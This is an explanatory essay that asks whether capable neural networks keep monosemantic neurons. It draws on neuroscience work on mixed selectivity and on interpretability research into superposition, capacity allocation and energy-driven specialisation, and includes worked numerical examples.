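# Should we expect monosemantic neurons in capable networks? The evidence from mixed selectivity

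## What dedicated and mixed neurons are

A neuron with mixed selectivity responds to more than one thing at once. For example, a neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex may fire for a particular picture during one task and stay silent for the same picture during another. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024, quoted in Medical Xpress, 2024) call the property "ubiquitous" across species and brain functions. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that complex thought depends on it, because a brain of highly specialised neurons could learn only a few simple tasks.

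Artificial neural networks also consist of units called neurons. Some respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text, and many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, would like more neurons of the first kind, because a person can look at one and learn what the network has detected. But if the brain's most flexible areas use neurons that respond to mixtures, should we expect a capable artificial network to lose its dedicated neurons? The question is open, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability, says it is also unsettled whether designers should encourage dedicated neurons or inhibit them.

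The question is hard partly because neuroscientists and interpretability researchers classify neurons by different tests, so the same neuron can count as mixed in one field and dedicated in the other.

### Neurons and features

In the brain, a neuron is a nerve cell, and its response is usually its firing rate. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each piece of text becomes a vector that passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (or MLP), which works on each position separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result. These coordinates are the neurons, and a second matrix turns their values into an update that is added to the vector. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent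 Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri et al., 2026) reports about 40 thousand neurons in language models with roughly 100 million parameters and about 2 million in models with 30 billion.

The nonlinear function matters to the definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that if a layer has no such function, one could rotate all its vectors and undo the rotation in the next set of weights. The network would behave identically, but its coordinates would be completely different, so it would be pointless to ask what a single coordinate means. A function that acts on one coordinate at a time breaks this symmetry and makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

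A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". It is hard to define the term more precisely. Elhage and colleagues consider counting any function of the input, but that would make "cat plus car" a feature. They also consider counting only concepts that people understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that a network discovers before chemists do. They settle loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. The circularity is a serious problem when asking whether capable networks have dedicated neurons, because the definition assumes that large enough networks do. The looser definition at the start of this paragraph leaves that question open to measurement.

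### Two colours and two shapes

A set of pictures might vary in colour (red or blue) and shape (circle or square), which gives four combinations, or conditions. The table lists five neurons' responses to each condition.

| Neuron | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Interaction | In neuroscience | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pure | monosemantic |
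| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | pure | monosemantic |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | linear mixed | polysemantic |
| "Red circle" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | nonlinear mixed | monosemantic |
| Red circles and blue squares | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | nonlinear mixed | polysemantic |

The colour neuron and the shape neuron have pure selectivity because each one's response depends on only one variable. The sum neuron has linear mixed selectivity because its response is a weighted sum of a response to colour and a response to shape. The last two neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity because no such sum can reproduce their responses.

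The interaction column tests for this. Each value is the sum of the responses to the red circle and the blue square, minus the sum of the responses to the red square and the blue circle. If the neuron's response is a colour part plus a shape part, the value must be zero, because each pair contains red, blue, circle and square once. Any other value means that the neuron is nonlinear. In *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, Taylor and Xu (2024) define nonlinear mixed selectivity the same way, as an interaction effect between two variables.

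Neuroscientists care about the difference because it affects what a linear readout can do. A linear readout is a downstream neuron or classifier that weights its inputs, sums them and applies a threshold. Fusi and colleagues use it as a conservative test of whether information is in a usable form, since it requires only a single unit. Suppose that an animal must respond to red circles and blue squares but ignore red squares and blue circles, and that the readout receives input only from the colour, shape and sum neurons. Whatever the weights, the readout's totals for the red circle and blue square add up to the same number as its totals for the red square and blue circle. The first two totals therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it, so the readout cannot do the task, even though the colour and shape neurons together identify every picture perfectly.

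Geometry gives the same result. Treat each neuron's response as an axis, so that each picture becomes a point in space. With the colour, shape and sum neurons the four points are (1,1,2), (1,0,1), (0,1,1) and (0,0,0). The last coordinate is always the sum of the other two, so the points lie on a plane. The dimensionality of a population is the number of independent axes needed to place its responses to all conditions, and here it is two. Now swap the sum neuron for the "red circle" neuron. The points become (1,1,1), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,0), the corners of a tetrahedron, and the dimensionality rises to three. A readout with weights of −1 on colour, −1 on shape and +2 on "red circle" gives totals of 0, −1, −1 and 0, and a threshold of −½ solves the task. Of the 16 ways to divide four pictures into "respond" and "ignore", a linear readout can manage 14 from the plane and all 16 from the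 tetrahedron. (Some papers also count the offset of the points from the origin, which turns two and three into three and four.)

### One neuron, two labels

The "red circle" neuron is a conjunction neuron, which fires only for one combination of values. Taylor and Xu list such cells as a familiar case of nonlinear mixed selectivity, alongside the hypothetical "grandmother" cell and the neurons in the human hippocampus that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston. In their description, an Aniston cell responds to the conjunction of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" but to none of these alone.

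An interpretability researcher would call the same cell monosemantic. A neuron is monosemantic, or dedicated, if it responds to one coherent feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. "Red circle" and "Jennifer Aniston" each count as one coherent feature. Neuroscientists do not all agree on the Aniston cell either. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, cite it as a rare neuron that is highly selective for a single feature, rather than a mixed one.

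The polysemantic neurons that interpretability researchers complain about look quite different. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some typical examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. Neuron 1929 in its penultimate layer responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Neuron 1506 responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

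Writers in interpretability have nonetheless tended to conflate the two ideas. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) more cautiously calls mixed selectivity "a similar notion". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, keep them apart, and the table suggests that they are right. One of the two nonlinear mixed neurons in the table is monosemantic. One of the two polysemantic neurons is only linearly mixed, so it adds nothing to the dimensionality that the colour and shape neurons already provide.

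The two terms also come from different kinds of study. Studies of mixed selectivity use variables that an experimenter chooses and crosses, so that, for example, every colour appears with every shape. Crossing makes the variables statistically independent, as the definition in *Mixed selectivity* requires. Polysemanticity concerns unrelated features in natural input, which nobody has crossed. Testing whether neuron 1929 combines lipstick and boars linearly or nonlinearly would require pictures containing both, and a collection of ordinary photographs probably has few. The usual explanations differ too. Fusi and colleagues explain mixing by its benefits to a readout, while the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

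So findings from neuroscience don't transfer directly to artificial networks. Even if a cortical area is full of nonlinear mixed neurons, an artificial network could still be full of "red circle" neurons, each easy to interpret.

### How far the labels depend on the observer

Whether a neuron counts as dedicated or mixed depends on the variables used to describe it. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both the size and the probability of a reward. The neuron is mixed with respect to those two variables, but it may be unmixed with respect to the value of the action, which combines them.

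We can also describe the four pictures in the table by colour and "match", where red circles and blue squares match and the other two do not. These variables identify the pictures just as well as colour and shape. But the bottom neuron in the table now has pure selectivity for match, and the shape neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, since it fires for red pictures that match and blue ones that do not. Neither the neurons' responses nor the four points have changed, so, as Kaufman and colleagues stress, the dimensionality of the population is the same whichever variables the experimenter chooses. This makes dimensionality a more robust measure than a count of pure or mixed cells.

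It is also hard to prove that a neuron is dedicated to one feature. Vaccari and colleagues warn that a neuron that looks selective for one feature may be a mixed neuron that researchers haven't tested enough. For example, if an experiment varied only colour and all its pictures were circles, the "red circle" neuron would look selective for colour alone.

Interpretability researchers face a similar problem in deciding how finely to divide features. Dravid and colleagues observe that a unit that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. The same ambiguity affects neurons that detect a particular written word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined such neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By its index, 67.3% of them ignore which sense the word has, and only 0.1% pick out a sense. A neuron that detected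 "bank" regardless of sense would fire in texts about rivers and in texts about money. It would look polysemantic to anyone who expected neurons to stand for meanings, even though it responds to only one string of letters. The paper concludes that most of the neurons flagged by standard measures of polysemanticity are word detectors of this kind.

The measured proportion of monosemantic neurons also depends on the testing procedure. Dravid and colleagues tested neurons in vision models by showing GPT-5.4 the images that most strongly activated each neuron and asking whether a single visual feature explained them all. As they increased the number of images from 2 to 50, the proportion of neurons that passed fell, but the gap between the two groups of neurons they compared held steady. Claims that a given percentage of neurons are monosemantic therefore deserve some suspicion. Comparisons between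 groups or between models are more reliable, provided they use the same procedure throughout.

### Number, share and cleanness

The claim that a network "loses its dedicated neurons" as it grows could mean that their number falls, that their share of all neurons falls, or that each one responds less cleanly to its feature. These three measures can change in different directions.

A large network can have more dedicated neurons than a small one even if they make up a smaller share of the total. For example, if a small network has 1,000 dedicated neurons out of 40,000 and a large one has 10,000 out of 2 million, the number is ten times higher in the large network, but the share is 0.5% instead of 2.5%. A researcher who inspects neurons at random will find dedicated ones less often in the large network, even though a search for a neuron that tracks French text is more likely to succeed there.

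Neurons can be more or less cleanly dedicated. A colour neuron with responses of 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to the four pictures responds mostly to colour and slightly to shape. Whether it counts as dedicated depends on the researcher's threshold, so any count or share of dedicated neurons depends on that threshold too. Average cleanness over all neurons can also mislead, because it can stay the same while the dedicated neurons become cleaner and the rest become more mixed. "Sparsity" sometimes means how many neurons are active on a given input, which doesn't determine the number, share or cleanness of dedicated neurons.

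The argument from flexible readouts affects the three claims differently. In the example, the population reached its full dimensionality with the colour and shape neurons still in place, so the argument gives no reason there for the number of dedicated neurons to fall. It does give a reason for nonlinear neurons to exist beside them, and if those are polysemantic, the share of dedicated neurons falls. It gives no reason for the dedicated neurons to be less clean, because the slightly impure colour neuron is a weighted sum of colour and shape. Its responses stay on the old plane, so the impurity doesn't help the readout. In a network with too few neurons for everything it must represent, however, a new mixed neuron might have to replace a dedicated one.

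## The case that capable networks mix

When a monkey trains on a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled neurons in its prefrontal cortex take part. Fusi and colleagues see two possible explanations. Either the task takes up so much of the area that a monkey could learn only two or three tasks, or neurons can do more than one job. They favour the second. They also argue that a brain of specialised neurons "would be hamstrung" even if it never ran out of neurons.

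This is because a specialised population, like the colour and shape neurons, can encode everything relevant to a task but in a format that prevents a linear readout from implementing some rules the task might require. With mixed neurons, a linear readout can implement those rules too.

### Fourteen rules out of sixteen

For each of the four pictures, let c be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let s be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. A rule assigns "respond" or "ignore" to each picture, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules.

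Of the 14 rules that a linear readout can implement from the colour and shape neurons alone, two are trivial (always respond, never respond), four pick out a single picture, four pick out all pictures but one, and four depend only on colour or only on shape. The two rules it cannot implement are the matching rule, "red circle or blue square", and its opposite, "red square or blue circle". These depend on whether two variables agree, which many tasks require knowing. *Mixed selectivity* gives the example of a mouse that smells either banana or strawberry on another mouse's breath, learns that the fruit is safe, and should then eat only the matching fruit.

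We can derive the number 14 by adding the pictures one at a time. With only the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, the readout could implement all eight possible rules. The blue square's total always equals the red square's total plus the blue circle's, minus the red circle's. If the readout responds to the red circle and ignores the other two, the blue square's total must therefore be below the threshold, so the readout ignores it too. If the readout ignores the red circle and responds to the other two, it must also respond to the blue square. For each of the remaining six rules, some weights put the blue square above the threshold and others put it below, so the total is 2 + 6 × 2 = 14 rules.

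The information theorist Thomas Cover gave the general count in 1965. For p points, the number of rules that a linear readout can implement is

C(p,d) = 2·Σ(k=0 to d−1) binom(p−1,k)

where binom(p−1,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from p−1. Here d is the dimensionality of the points plus one for the adjustable threshold. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which for points on a plane means that no three lie on a line. The four pictures lie on a plane, so p = 4 and d = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

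The formula comes from the same step as the derivation above. Adding one point to p others gives C(p+1,d) = C(p,d) + C(p,d−1). The last term counts the rules that leave the new point free, which are those whose dividing line or plane can pass through it. Forcing the line or plane through a point uses up one dimension, so this term has d−1 instead of d. For the pictures, the two terms are 8 and 6.

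Adding the "red circle" neuron, whose response is the product cs, lets the readout compute the two missing rules. With the weights given earlier and a constant of 1, the readout computes 1 − c − s + 2cs, which is 1 for the matching pictures and 0 for the others. The opposite rule is c + s − 2cs. The readout now has four adjustable numbers (three weights and a threshold) for four pictures, so it can produce any pattern of responses. Cover's formula also gives 16 patterns, since it gains one more term when d = 4.

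### Why the limit matters more in larger tasks

Only two rules out of 16 are lost here, but the proportion of lost rules rises steeply with the number of variables. If every variable has two values and every neuron has pure selectivity, each new variable adds one dimension, however many neurons encode it, but doubles the number of conditions and squares the number of rules.

| Two-valued variables | Conditions | Possible rules | Rules available from pure neurons | Share |
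|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 3% |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |

(For three or more variables these exact counts are lower than Cover's formula gives, because some groups of four corners of a cube lie on a plane and so the points are not in general position.)

The gap also grows when the variables have more values. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with k values each, which make k² conditions. Pure neurons can supply at most 2k − 1 dimensions, counting the offset. With ten values each, that is 19 dimensions for 100 conditions, whereas nonlinear mixed neurons could supply all 100. The mixed neurons must differ from one another, since a second copy of the "red circle" neuron adds no new dimension.

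Most of the missing rules are arbitrary, so their absence probably matters little. A rule drawn at random for 32 conditions is a list of which ones call for a response, and neither a monkey nor a language model often needs to follow such a list. A population also doesn't need full dimensionality to support many rules. By Cover's formula, a readout can implement half of all possible rules when the dimensionality d is half the number of conditions p.

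The neuroscientists don't recommend mixing everything. *Mixed selectivity* points out that V two-valued variables make 2^V conditions, so full dimensionality for 20 variables would take about a million neurons. If the variables divide into two tasks of ten each, and the brain mixes only those relevant to the current task, about two thousand neurons are enough. Mixing also makes it harder to generalise to new situations, because a population that represents every situation in full detail is poor at ignoring irrelevant differences. Fusi and colleagues say that when a task depends on a single variable, the best representation encodes only that variable.

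A network therefore needs some nonlinear mixed neurons for simple readouts to implement rules that combine variables. The number depends on the rules.

### Learning a new task by changing the readout

With a high-dimensional population, an animal can learn a new task without changing the population. In the example, a readout that implements the matching rule can switch to responding to red pictures by changing its three weights to 1, 0 and 0. A simple learning rule can find such weights because it needs only the readout's inputs and errors. If the population contained only colour and shape neurons, learning the matching rule would require changing the neurons that feed the readout. *Mixed selectivity* notes that this takes a more sophisticated algorithm that can work out how each earlier neuron contributed to the error.

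Miller and Fusi (2013), in *Limber Neurons for a Nimble Mind*, add that learning algorithms converge faster on high-dimensional populations. For both advantages, they cite a model by Rigotti, Ben Dayan Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Internal Representation of Task Rules by Recurrent Dynamics*. The model is a recurrent network, whose neurons feed back into each other, and it performs tasks in which the right response depends on the current rule. It represents each rule as a stable pattern of activity. Because the same picture must have different effects under different rules, some neurons must respond selectively to combinations of pictures and internal states.

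In the model, neurons with random connections to the sensory inputs and to the rest of the network acquire mixed selectivity automatically. On average, the network needs only three times as many of these neurons as a network designed for the task. The number needed grows linearly with the number of events and internal states, provided that each neuron responds to a large proportion of the events. If the network had a separate neuron for each pairing of an event with a state, the number would grow with the number of events times the number of states.

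That proviso is the best argument in this literature for neurons that interpretability researchers would call polysemantic. A neuron that responds to a large, random selection of events doesn't represent a single coherent feature. But random connections help a brain that can't tailor each neuron to the task. The purpose-built network needed only a third as many neurons. Artificial networks are closer to the purpose-built kind because they are trained by backpropagation, which computes how each weight contributes to the network's error.

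### Sending a message through noisy neurons

Nerve cells are noisy, so the same picture produces different firing on different occasions. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixing helps preserve a message despite this noise, regardless of what the readout does with it.

In their model, each stimulus has K features, and each feature takes one of n values. A code of order O has one neuron for each combination of values that any O features can take, so an order-1 code is purely selective. For the four pictures, the order-1 code has neurons for red, blue, circle and square, and each picture activates two of them. The order-2 code has one neuron per picture, and each picture activates only its own. The model adds random noise to the responses, and a decoder guesses which stimulus most likely produced them.

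Mistakes are most likely between the stimuli with the most similar responses. In both codes, changing one feature switches one neuron off and another on, so the closest response patterns are √2 apart. But the order-2 code uses half as much energy, defined in the model as the sum of squared responses. If its responses are strengthened until both codes use the same energy, its closest patterns are √2 times further apart than the other code's. In general, a code of order O for K features has a squared distance per unit of energy of 2O/K, so more mixing always moves the closest patterns further apart at the same energy.

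Johnston and colleagues approximate the error rate as

error rate ≈ N × Q(SNR × √(O/2K))

where N is the number of stimuli at the minimum distance, SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Because Q falls very quickly as x grows, a modest increase in distance prevents a great many errors. For three features with five values each and an SNR of 9, the formula gives roughly one error in 700 for the pure code, one in 800,000 for order 2 and one in 80 million for order 3. Their simulations likewise show pure codes making several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code.

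This comparison gives each code the same energy for firing but ignores the energy needed to keep neurons alive. That favours mixing, because the mixed codes in this example need 75 and 125 neurons while the pure code needs 15. Johnston and colleagues therefore also compare codes with the same total energy, counting both maintenance and firing. They place no limit on how strongly a single neuron can respond, which helps pure codes concentrate their energy on a few neurons. Even so, some mixed code separates the stimuli better than the pure code whenever total energy is at least n²K², or 225 of the model's units in the example.

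Mixing doesn't always help. With maximal mixing, every wrong answer is equally likely, so a decoder that misreads an angle of 90° may guess 180° as readily as 100°. If the size of the error matters and energy is scarce, less mixed and pure codes do better. The best order of mixing also falls as the number of values per feature rises. The benefit also depends on mixing nonlinearly. Shi and colleagues describe a model in which neurons average their inputs, and mixing in that model makes it harder to recover the stimuli from noisy responses.

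Johnston and colleagues tested whether the brain mixes variables for reliability by analysing recordings from monkeys that categorised moving patterns and, on some trials, also made an eye movement unrelated to the category. No rule in the task combined the two variables, so mixing them was not needed for a flexible readout. Yet 31 of 61 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area responded to at least one combination of category and eye movement, while 40 responded to at least one of the variables separately. This fits the reliability explanation, but it would also fit if the brain mixes variables by default in case a future task combines them.

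The reliability argument applies less well to artificial networks than the readout argument does. Apart from rounding, a trained network computes the same activations from the same input every time, and on ordinary hardware a silent neuron takes as much computation as an active one. The mixed neurons in this model are also conjunction neurons, which an interpretability researcher would call dedicated. Johnston and colleagues note that rotating the responses, so that nearly every neuron takes part in representing every stimulus, would leave the distances between them unchanged. So the benefit comes from dimensionality and is no reason to prefer neurons that respond to unrelated things.

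### From the cortex to larger language models

The readout argument carries over to transformers more easily because a neuron in a feed-forward layer also takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. *Mixed selectivity* calls mixing "almost unavoidable" in artificial units whose inputs carry different signals. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* cites the neuroscientists' work on flexible, high-dimensional populations when it discusses polysemantic neurons.

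In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that a decline in monosemantic neurons is a key reason some abilities of neural networks improve suddenly once the networks pass a certain size. They think a network does better when it builds up general and abstract functions than when it ties neurons to specific features. If they are right, training already reduces the number of monosemantic neurons as a side effect, and engineers could improve networks by suppressing these neurons deliberately.

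They base this on observations of language models rather than on the theory of readouts. They searched Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, for neurons that respond to French text, and silenced these neurons one at a time in models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. This made the models' predictions of French text worse, but the effect was smaller in the larger models. They also cite reports that monosemantic neurons are "sparser" in larger models.

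Neither observation establishes the hypothesis. A larger model may suffer less from losing a French neuron because it has several of them, and so has more dedicated neurons than the small model. "Sparser" could mean that the neurons are rarer or that each one fires less often. Even if dedicated neurons do become rarer as models grow, many other things change with size, so the decline might be unrelated to the improvement.

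The neuroscientists' theory would supply the missing support if it showed that more capable networks need more mixing and that the extra mixed neurons replace dedicated ones. On the first point, *Mixed selectivity* says that a network trained by backpropagation on a particular task may need only a few specific nonlinear neurons, so even a complex task doesn't guarantee a high-dimensional population. High dimensionality matters most when the task a population will serve isn't known in advance, or when an animal must switch between many tasks. A language model falls between these cases, because backpropagation shapes all its neurons but the model has to handle a huge variety of requests. This variety is the best reason to expect more mixing in more capable models.

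Training on many tasks doesn't necessarily produce random mixtures, however. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks at once and found that the units formed clusters. Fusi and colleagues describe successful deep networks as balancing stages that expand dimensionality, to keep different inputs apart, with stages that reduce it, so that, for example, different views of an object lead to the same response. Fusi and colleagues connect this reduction with the neurons in the visual cortex that respond to highly specific things.

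The neuroscientists don't predict that mixed neurons will replace dedicated ones in artificial networks. Discussing the 2013 monkey recordings with MIT News, in *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, Fusi said, "You need a significant proportion of these neurons." That sets a minimum for mixed neurons but allows the rest to specialise. According to *Mixed selectivity*, specialised neurons are as useful to a linear readout as linear mixed ones, and they consume less energy when activity can't be negative. Miller and Fusi think specialisation is the exception in the cortex, but they still expect it in the primary sensory and motor areas and "for exceptionally important information like faces".

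## The case that important features keep their own neurons

Some researchers have seen specialised neurons as the normal way to represent anything important, whereas Miller and Fusi treat them as an exception. In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the physiologist Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" in which the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of a very large number, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as one a single word might name. A scene activates several of these neurons, much as a sentence uses several words, so the doctrine doesn't require a separate neuron for each scene.

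In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended a more specific claim, which he restates in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. He holds that single neurons code for familiar categories, such as a well-known person, an object or a word. On this view, such a neuron may respond weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold. Critics object that no brain has enough neurons for six billion faces. Bowers replies that nobody proposed neurons for unfamiliar faces, and that a person who can't tell one tulip from another needs only a neuron for tulips.

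Neither proposal explains how a network should divide its neurons among features when it has fewer neurons than features worth representing. Research on superposition has produced a theory of this, which predicts that important features get priority.

### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass many features through a narrow layer and recover them on the other side. The input x lists the values of n features. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a high S means that each feature is rarely present. The network computes

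h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has fewer than n coordinates, b is a list of constants, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which feature i moves h. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i matters.

A network that represents more features than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions, so those features interfere with each other. Without the ReLU, this interference always adds more error than representing an extra feature removes, so the best network keeps the most important features, one per dimension, and drops the rest. The ReLU can remove some of the interference, particularly when few features are present at once. When all the features were always present, networks with 20 features and five dimensions kept only the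 five most important, as they would without the ReLU. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store several per dimension, starting with the less important ones.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop either feature or store both in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If it stores both, it outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. These outputs are exact when only one feature is present, but when both are present, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values.

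Let each feature be present with probability p = 1 − S, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. The losses are then

drop the second: I(p/3 − p²/4)

drop the first: p/3 − p²/4

share: (1 + I)p²/6

The first two losses come from the variance of the dropped feature, since the best the network can do is output that feature's average. The third contains p² because sharing causes errors only when both features are present.

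| Chance that each feature is present | Dropped if its importance is below | Takes the whole dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 198 |

Between the two values, the features share the dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and rarity and found the same three outcomes with sharp boundaries between them.

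An important feature is more likely to get a dimension of its own, but rarity makes this less likely. If a model has one dimension for two features that each appear in 1% of inputs, one feature must be almost 200 times as important as the other for the dimension to represent it alone. The ratio is this high partly because there is only one dimension to divide.

### How much of a dimension a feature gets

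Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two equally strong features in opposite directions have ½ each, and three spaced evenly around a circle have ⅔ each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, D.

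When the loss is at its minimum, adding capacity would reduce it at the same rate, λ, for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if adding capacity reduces the loss faster than λ right up to the limit of 1, and it gets nothing if even the first small addition would reduce the loss more slowly than λ. Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each equal addition reduced the loss more than the last, the best solution would give every feature a whole dimension or none.

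Scherlis and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a network that squares its activations and must compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The features have an average of zero and a variance of 1. Their rarity enters through the kurtosis, k, which is the average of xᵢ⁴. For a feature that is present with probability p and always has the same size, positive or negative, k is 1/p. When k is greater than 3, the best network gives feature i

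- a whole dimension if vᵢ > λ
- part of a dimension if vᵢ is between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ
- nothing if vᵢ < 2λ/(k − 1).

When k is 3 or less, no features share, and the D most important ones get a dimension each.

Suppose that one of N features is V times as important as each of the others. In this model it gets a whole dimension whenever V is at least (N − 1)/(D − 1), however rare the features are. With a million features and 10,000 dimensions, being about 100 times as important is enough. With a single dimension, the formula puts no upper limit on the importance required, which is why the requirement in the two-feature example kept rising as the features became rarer. Doubling the size of the layer while keeping the same features roughly halves the V required.

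### From a dimension to a neuron

A feature can have a dimension to itself without having a neuron to itself. For example, one feature might raise the activity of two neurons equally, while another raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. The two directions are perpendicular, so each feature has a capacity of 1, but both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, not by what single neurons respond to.

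The network that Scherlis and colleagues solve gives the same output under each of these arrangements, because its output is the sum of its squared activations plus a constant, and rotating the activations doesn't change that sum. So the model predicts which features get whole dimensions, but not that those dimensions line up with neurons, even though squaring acts on each neuron separately.

A ReLU on the narrow layer encourages features to line up with individual neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added one, many neurons became dedicated to a single feature, and more became polysemantic as the features grew rarer. That network didn't need the extra ReLU, so they also trained networks on a task that does, computing the absolute value of each feature (|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)). These networks had 100 features and 40 neurons, and each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before.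 At intermediate rarity, many neurons were dedicated while others were highly polysemantic, and the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. This is the most direct support from the toy models for the idea that important features keep their own neurons.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) attributes the alignment to the energy that neural activity uses. A nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate. To encode a variable that swings above and below its average, it needs a baseline rate high enough to leave room for the downward swings, and a higher baseline uses more energy.

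For example, let two independent variables e₁ and e₂ each range from −1 to 1. Two specialised neurons can encode them as e₁ + 1 and e₂ + 1, where the baseline of 1 keeps activity from going negative. Two mixed neurons could encode the same information rotated, as 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, but each would need a baseline of 1.4 because its signal can fall to −1.4. If energy is the average squared activity, it equals the variance plus the squared baseline. Both pairs have the same total variance, but the squared baselines add up to 2 for the specialised pair and 3.92 for the mixed pair.

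Whittington and colleagues prove the general result for independent variables with the same variance and a symmetric range. If neurons respond linearly, can't have negative activity and must keep a fixed total variance, each neuron responds to at most one variable when energy is minimized. They prove a similar result for networks that receive only mixtures of the variables and must reconstruct them. The corrected version of that theorem also assumes that the responses are linear in the underlying variables and the readout weights have a fixed total size.

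In their experiments with shallow linear networks, specialised neurons appeared only when training combined non-negative activity with penalties on both activity and weights. Penalising activity to make it sparse did not produce them. In deeper networks whose inputs were nonlinear distortions of the variables, neurons in the early layers stayed mixed and those in the later layers specialised. This fits the readout argument too, since the early layers were followed by more nonlinear computation.

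Independence turns out to be a stronger condition than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, show that what mainly matters is whether the variables reach their extremes together. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated variables, a mixed neuron with baseline b uses less energy than two specialised neurons with baselines b₁ and b₂ if

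b² < b₁² + b₂²

If both variables can reach their minimums at the same time, a neuron that adds them needs a baseline of b = b₁ + b₂, and specialised neurons always use less energy. Suppose instead that |e₁| + |e₂| never exceeds 1.4, which removes the corners of the square of possible values. A neuron that encodes e₁ + e₂ then needs a baseline of only 1.4. Mixing now saves energy, because the squared baseline is 1.96, slightly less than the specialised pair's total of 2.

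For linear networks that reproduce their inputs, Dorrell and colleagues derive an exact condition for specialisation that depends on the variables' extreme values and correlations. The best network specialises completely if every extreme of one variable occurs with every extreme of the others, even if some of these combinations (the corners of the data) are uncommon. In one demonstration, removing a single data point changed the best solution from specialised to mixed. Nonlinear networks showed the same tendency. Removing the corners caused much more mixing than adding correlations that left them in place.

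This account explains mixed selectivity without appealing to flexible readouts. Dorrell and colleagues add that some mixed neurons may only look mixed. They simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded one object. The neurons for the third object would appear to respond to both of the others if an experimenter knew about only those two.

The nonlinearity may also matter for populations. In *Embedding dimension of neural manifolds and the structure of mixed selectivity*, Langdon and Engel (2025) prove that in recurrent networks of firing-rate neurons, the number of distinct cell types approaches the dimensionality of the population's activity. Random mixtures appear only when that dimensionality is high. A cell type here is a group of neurons with similar responses, and each neuron in it may still represent more than one feature.

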